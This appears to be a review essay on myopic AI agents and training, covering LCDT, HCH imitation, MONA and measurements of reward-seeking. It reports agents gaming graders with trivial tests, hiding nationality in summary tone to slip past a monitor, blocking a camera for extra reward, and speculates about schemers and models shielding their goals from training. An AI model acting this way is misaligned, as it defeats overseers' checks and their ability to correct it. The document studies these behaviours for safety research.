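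All of this depends on marking the decisions correctly. Holtman noted that this is easy in a hand-written game, but a learned model might represent the vases, conveyor belts and people in a room with a single node. Shimi and Hubinger say that their guarantees no longer hold if the AI models a human as a mechanism with no part that counts as an agent, because the AI would then be free to deceive that human. They hope that learned models will represent agents as a distinct category, or that an AI could copy the human habit of seeing agents nearly everywhere. Holtman thought that even imperfect marking would suppress some manipulation.

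One reader objected to calling this myopia, because an LCDT agent still plans for its future impact as long as the plan doesn't rely on influencing other agents. Shimi suggested "selective myopia" or "agent myopia", but the reader still found the word misleading. The objection is correct about time, since an LCDT agent could plan a century ahead in an environment with no other agents.

### The door and HCH

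LCDT has an obvious drawback, which Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge. An LCDT agent can't ask a person to open a door for it, because it believes that asking will make no difference. Holtman observed that, for the same reason, the agent would ignore any reward that depends on a human's judgment of its work, although it could still do well if a sensor supplied the reward.

The proposed solution is to use the agent as an imitator. Christiano's HCH is an idealized human who can consult copies of the same human, who can consult further copies, and so on. Given a hard question, the human at the top could divide it among copies, who would divide their parts in turn. Nobody can run this process at full size, but an AI might predict its answer. If the agent's utility depends only on whether its output matches HCH's, LCDT has no links to cut, because HCH's answer doesn't depend on the agent's output.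 The agent gives HCH's most probable answer, just as a CDT agent would.

LCDT also improves on CDT here. A CDT agent that can alter its own model of HCH has a reason to make that model always give the same answer, because that would make the answer easier to match. An LCDT agent sees no benefit in this, since the humans in the model are marked as agents.

Collman suspected that these same marks would interfere with the imitation. A program that gives the same answers as HCH behaves like an agent, so a consistent test should mark it as one. The LCDT agent would then misjudge the effect of any adjustment to its own simulation. Hubinger called this a real concern. He thought the agent would look for ways to simulate HCH without creating agents inside itself, which might be safer, but acknowledged there might be no efficient way to do it.

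### The dispute over imitation

Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (November 2021) proposes a plan, centered on a myopic agent, for aligning systems built with existing machine learning methods. The plan begins by describing a simple, natural class of agents that can do whatever people need from a powerful AI but never have a reason to deceive. Hubinger cited LCDT as evidence that such agents are possible, but he didn't expect the final version to resemble it, because specifying what counts as an agent makes LCDT less simple than he wanted. He thought recognizing these agents would be harder than describing them.

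Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the description was the hard part. He asked how a myopic system could do a task big enough to change humanity's prospects, such as designing nanotechnology. The design must have the right effects over hours and days, so producing it means solving a problem about the future. He thought it was irrelevant that the system looks like a myopic HCH inside, just as it is irrelevant that its transistors contain no models of the future.

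A commenter called TekhneMakre summarized this as a conservation law: if an AI's plans reliably achieve chosen distant results, the AI must have reasoned about those results. Yudkowsky endorsed the summary, and Hubinger agreed with it. Hubinger's imitator would reason about the distant future as much as necessary, but only to work out what HCH would say. It would have no preference about how the future goes, so it would have no motive of its own to deceive anyone.

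John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, predicted the reply that the long-range planning would now sit inside HCH, which would become either the dangerous part or the part that isn't capable enough. Hubinger didn't think HCH was dangerous, but he agreed that it was probably too weak. He proposed stronger targets, such as the hypothesis that scores highest when its prior probability, as judged by HCH, is multiplied by how well it fits the data. Shimi had been less confident than Hubinger that HCH would be free of deception.

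The commenter dxu, trying to represent Yudkowsky's view, pressed this point by arguing that an accurate imitation of a deceptive process will deceive. An imitation too crude to reproduce the deception will probably also miss the planning that made the process useful, because both come from reasoning about how to reach goals. Hubinger said the first claim was obviously true, and that the solution was to imitate something that doesn't deceive. This answer is consistent, but it makes the plan depend on finding a target that is both safe and powerful. Myopia doesn't help with choosing that target, though it can keep the imitator from adding deception of its own.

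Edouard Harris restated the plan as having an AI imitate a trustworthy man named Bob at a million times normal speed, so that the imitated Bob can spend a million years on the problem. Yudkowsky objected that nobody will be able to make a copy that good until many years after less careful AI has ended the world, and that imperfect copies, scaled up to do enormous amounts of work, would themselves be lethal. Hubinger accepted this as an objection to training a model until it behaves like Bob, since such a model might have some other goal that produces Bob-like behavior. But he was claiming that a certain kind of agent, if it really had the goal of imitating something safe, would do so safely.

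Evan Hubinger asked TekhneMakre how a model with the goal of imitating him would end up deceiving anyone, assuming that he never would. TekhneMakre conceded that it plausibly wouldn't, but thought such a model would be extremely unnatural, because to imitate a person well it would have to organize its own thinking and reason about distant consequences, and an agent that does this is already close to one that plots. Ngo asked why imitating HCH should be an easier goal to instill than doing what the human wants, since a model trained to imitate HCH might adopt HCH's long-term goals. Hubinger agreed that training on imitation alone would probably lead to this, and said that the later steps of his plan were meant to prevent it.

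By the end, both sides agreed that a pure imitator of a safe process would add no deception, and that a useful imitator would have to understand long-range planning. They still disagreed about whether such an imitator is a natural enough kind of agent to aim for.

*Recursive forecasting* (Arun, 2026) proposes a different way to get long-range forecasts from a short-sighted model, one that cares only about scoring well within about a month. If asked in August about a November election, such a model may give an answer that merely looks impressive. Instead, it can be asked in August what it will predict in September about its own October forecast. Each answer is scored a month later against the model's next answer, except the October forecast, which is scored against the election result. If the model expects a later forecast to contain a mistake, it should also expect its later self to have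 a reason to correct it, so its best strategy at every step is to predict the real result.

This puts the long horizon in the scoring scheme, so the model doesn't need to imitate a far-sighted planner. It works only if the developers control the rewards until the last step and the model believes they will follow through. Forecasts that influence events could still become self-fulfilling. Arun mentions LCDT models as a possible remedy, but says they have their own problems. Arun also warns that the forecasts become much less reliable if developers train another AI to get favorable ones. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example would probably have a similar problem, because someone would have to search many designs for one with a favorable forecast.

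## Whether training produces short-sighted agents and keeps them so

Hubinger's plan describes a myopic agent that would be safe, but it also needs a training process that produces one. In his post *Partial Agency*, Demski argued that learning favors myopia by default.

Suppose a network answers a series of questions, and a slightly worse answer to one adds 1 to its loss but makes the next question easier, taking 5 off its loss there. On the first question, training weakens whatever parts of the network gave the worse answer. On the next, it strengthens whatever parts gave the easy answer, which may not be the parts that made the question easy. Demski compares them to parasites, because they benefit from the reduction of 5 without being penalized for the increase of 1. The network can keep manipulating later questions this way if the same parts give the worse answer and exploit the easier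 question, but he thought this would be fragile.

Reinforcement learning credits an action with rewards that come later, but Demski still expected it to produce some myopia, because a learner has to face a situation repeatedly to learn from it. Resetting the environment or discounting distant rewards separates these attempts, so little or no credit passes from one to the next. He offered this as rough intuition and saw an important exception. If training produces a part of the network that plans, that part can both set up a manipulation and exploit it, so it receives all the credit.

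Hubinger replied that training may still select a far-sighted agent if it behaves myopically during training, either because it discounts later rewards or because it is deceptive. He also suspected that far-sighted agents are often simpler, which would make them easier for training to find. Demski accepted the point about simplicity but proposed looking at the long run, when training that penalizes manipulation would select against manipulators. This works only against a model that is penalized for its manipulation during training, so it fails against a deceptive model that answers every training question well.

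### When an outer loop brings the future back

A commenter on Demski's post suggested that evolutionary algorithms would tend to produce far-sighted models, then withdrew the argument as incorrect. The following year, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that adding an evolutionary step to training can produce such models in at least some cases.

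In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its immediate reward by 1/2 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0 should still defect, because it ignores the next reward. A standard learning algorithm with γ = 0 almost always learned to defect.

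Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, the loop replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Many learners now cooperated, especially when the population was large and the intervals between replacements were short, although the rewards and the discount factor had not changed.

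The outer loop can do this by optimizing over a longer period than the learners do. It can also exploit the correlation between a learner's current and previous actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago, so it is collecting the higher reward when the loop compares scores. This resembles the superrational reasoning at the button, but the learners don't reason, since each policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting. The correlation was sometimes enough without an outer loop. With γ = 0, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, learned to mostly cooperate in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting point.

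Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a fix, which rotates the learners through parallel copies of the environment. When a learner makes a sacrifice, the next learner to arrive benefits instead. This brought cooperation close to its original level, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners. Swapping didn't work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training improved accuracy but also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. The copies of that environment become different over time, so the best behavior in one may not be the best in another.

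We can't infer from these toy systems whether a capable model would have myopic cognition, but they show that setting γ to zero inside a learning algorithm does not make the whole training process short-sighted. A company that trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the best evaluation results is also running an outer loop, which may select for traits that the reward does not favor.

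### Ngo's dilemma

Ngo objected in 2020 that myopic training either brings back the incentives it is supposed to remove or makes the agent less competent. If the overseer scores actions by their expected long-run effects, like the grader who judged a business email by next month's sales, actions that gain power or manipulate people can score well, as they can in ordinary reinforcement learning. If the overseer ignores long-run effects, the agent has no reason to learn anything that requires planning.

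Defenders conceded that the overseer has to work out where a plan leads, that an overseer who could give perfect approval could also give perfect rewards, and that myopic training need not produce myopic cognition. Their main argument was about the effect of small mistakes. Suppose an agent gets a reward for each berry it collects and discovers it could collect more by taking over the world. The extra berries reinforce the takeover. If a human scores each action instead, the human disapproves when the takeover begins, and the agent learns to stop. The human could also lower the reward for a takeover, but defenders thought people are better at judging actions than at specifying rewards.

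This reply depends on the human recognizing the takeover. Defenders were mostly thinking of schemes that keep the overseer more capable than the agent, for example by giving it AI assistance. They expected myopic training to have little or no advantage for an agent more capable than its overseer. Hubinger had a different answer for imitation, where the overseer produces its own answer and training scores the agent on how closely its answer matches. The overseer never judges the effects of the agent's answer, so manipulative effects don't raise the agent's score.

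### MONA

A team at Google DeepMind tested a version of the defenders' proposal. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its current reward plus its discounted later rewards. MONA trains it to maximize

r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward for action a in situation s, and A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer may predict what the action will lead to but must not observe it. The agent can still learn a long plan if the overseer sees the point of each step. It has no training incentive to set up a later payoff that the overseer doesn't foresee.

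MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several steps to get a high reward for undesired behavior, though no single step would be enough. In the coding task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A grader checks that the tests are correct but not that they cover the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorts, and it earned less of the measured reward but did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen.

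In the second task, the model summarizes a loan application and then decides whether to accept the application using only the summary. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality in the summary. The correct label matches the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and always matches their nationality. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent came close to this limit. The ordinary agent exceeded it by writing more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones, while the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

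However, the monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run, the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. The team thinks the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

The third task is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera sees this happen. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in for a second reward. Agents with a long horizon learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. MONA also trained the behavior out of an agent that started with it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports hacking rates of 91.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 0% for MONA with ideal approval. These figures come from data released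 by the original team, so they confirm the reported gap but don't test it independently.

One result supports the first half of Ngo's dilemma. For the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on outcomes, by having a frozen copy of the model read the summary and make the decision. The agent again hid nationality in the summary's tone, because the tone affected the copy's decision. Approval that relies on prediction can fail in the same way if the predictor is too good. Traders in a prediction market, for instance, might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward without the overseer learning why.

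The second half of the dilemma is partly right. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the value an expert would get by taking over after the action, a perfectly optimized MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. With ideal approval, the agent would be optimal. But MONA would struggle to find a move like AlphaGo's Move 37, which baffled top Go players, because an overseer who doesn't see why a move is good won't approve it. The team accepted that limitation for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, and did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

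MONA also does not prevent hacking that takes a single step. In the coding task, an agent could still write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer, or gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. An experiment with two bidders in a series of auctions was inconclusive because the ordinary agents never settled into the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent.

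MONA is the best evidence that myopic training can change what a model learns to do. It isn't evidence of myopic cognition, and Farquhar and colleagues say a model might pursue multi-step hacks for reasons that don't come from this training.

### Words and outcomes

Looking only as far as the next word is different from being short-sighted about outcomes. In its initial training, a language model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) of a fixed text, so it gains nothing by making a worse prediction now to make a later one easier. But its internal computation at each position also feeds into later predictions, and training adjusts that computation to improve them, so the model can prepare for words well ahead. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that a Claude model writing rhymed verse considered possible rhyme words before it began the line. Later reinforcement learning often scores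 whole responses, which rewards choosing early words for the sake of later ones. None of this shows whether a model cares about anything after its task, since even an agent with γ = 0 can plan a whole poem if each episode counts as one step.

### What present models might be seeking

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) distinguishes several goals that could make a model do well in training. A fitness-seeker, such as a reward-seeker, aims at whatever gets its behavior selected. A schemer wants influence only as a means to some further goal.

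| Type of model | What it aims at | How far ahead it cares |
|---|---|---|
| Return-on-the-action seeker | The reward that training credits to one action | The return on that action |
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | Reward in the current episode | The end of the episode |
| Influence-seeker | Shaping the behavior of the model that developers use | The next round of selection, or through deployment |
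| Schemer | A further goal that influence would serve | Possibly decades |

Redwood Research gives a reason to expect fitness-seekers rather than schemers. A schemer must keep checking whether doing well in training still serves its long-term goal. If it always does, the check never changes the schemer's behavior and might disappear. This argument, like Demski's, is about what training tends to favor, and Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all. It also thinks that MONA favors return-on-the-action seekers over reward-on-the-episode seekers, but could instead produce a mixture of other drives.

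Developers could look for a short horizon with what Redwood Research calls an honest test, in which they give the model control of its own training process in an isolated container and tell it truthfully what they are doing. A model that wants only reward in the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even though this will probably stop the developers from releasing it. Doing so corresponds to pressing the button in *Open Problems with Myopia*, and would suggest a short horizon. The test can fail if the model doesn't believe the offer. Training against the result could also teach the model to distrust such offers, or produce an influence-seeker that passes up the reward to stay hidden.

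A model's horizon may also lengthen later. Redwood Research suggests that a mostly short-sighted model with a few long-term goals could come to favor those goals as it reflects, because a goal such as maximizing current reward gives it little reason to preserve that goal. The model might also treat its whole deployment as one episode, which could be long enough for a takeover. Joe Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop goals that extend past the episode, whether the training episodes are long or short.

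Distant incentives could have a similar effect. AIs that take power in the future could reward a present model for having helped them. A model that cares about its reward no matter when it arrives might then act much like a schemer. A model that cares only about the present might do the same if it suspects that it is already in a simulation run by those AIs. This is the earlier problem of not knowing which moment is the present. Redwood Research calls these possibilities speculative. It suggests that developers could delete a monitoring model's transcripts so that nobody can use them to reward the model later, though other ways to reward it might remain.

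Arun's election example suggests another way to detect a short horizon. In it, an imaginary model forecasts very well up to a month ahead, which is as far ahead as forecasts could be checked against events during training. Its three-month forecasts are more polished but go wrong even on intermediate questions it should have been able to answer. Such a gap in a real model would be evidence that the model makes an effort only on what someone will soon check. It wouldn't identify the model's goal, since a model whose goal is to please its users could show the same pattern.

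To measure reward-seeking in real models, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The difference in how often the two copies use the style shows how far the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's.

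This difference tended to grow during reinforcement learning in checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Differences between other authorities stayed near zero. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to an open model that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack, and the difference on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

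This is good evidence that training can make a model's behavior depend on its beliefs about the grader, but it doesn't measure the horizon of the model's goals. The definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to avoid modification. A test of that horizon would have to vary what the model believes will happen later if it pleases the grader.

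Models' written reasoning has a similar limit. Højmark and colleagues note that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason about what the grader will reward without special prompting. In one example, a user asks a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of text describes a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number and returns 4. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. All of this concerns the present grade, so it doesn't reveal how far ahead the models' goals reach. Højmark and colleagues also caution that a model's written reasoning often doesn't match its final action.

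Reasoning about later effects would come closer to showing a long horizon. Suppose a model reasoned during training that giving the expected answer, instead of the one it believed was right, would keep training from removing its honesty. It would be considering effects beyond the current episode, like the robot that goes to corner A to keep its goal of reaching B. But a myopic model could also think about a distant effect and give it no weight, so the reasoning would be evidence about the model's goals only if it changed what the model did. A more direct test of horizon would be whether models give up reward to protect their goals from training, because a model that gives no weight to what happens after the episode has no reason to protect them.
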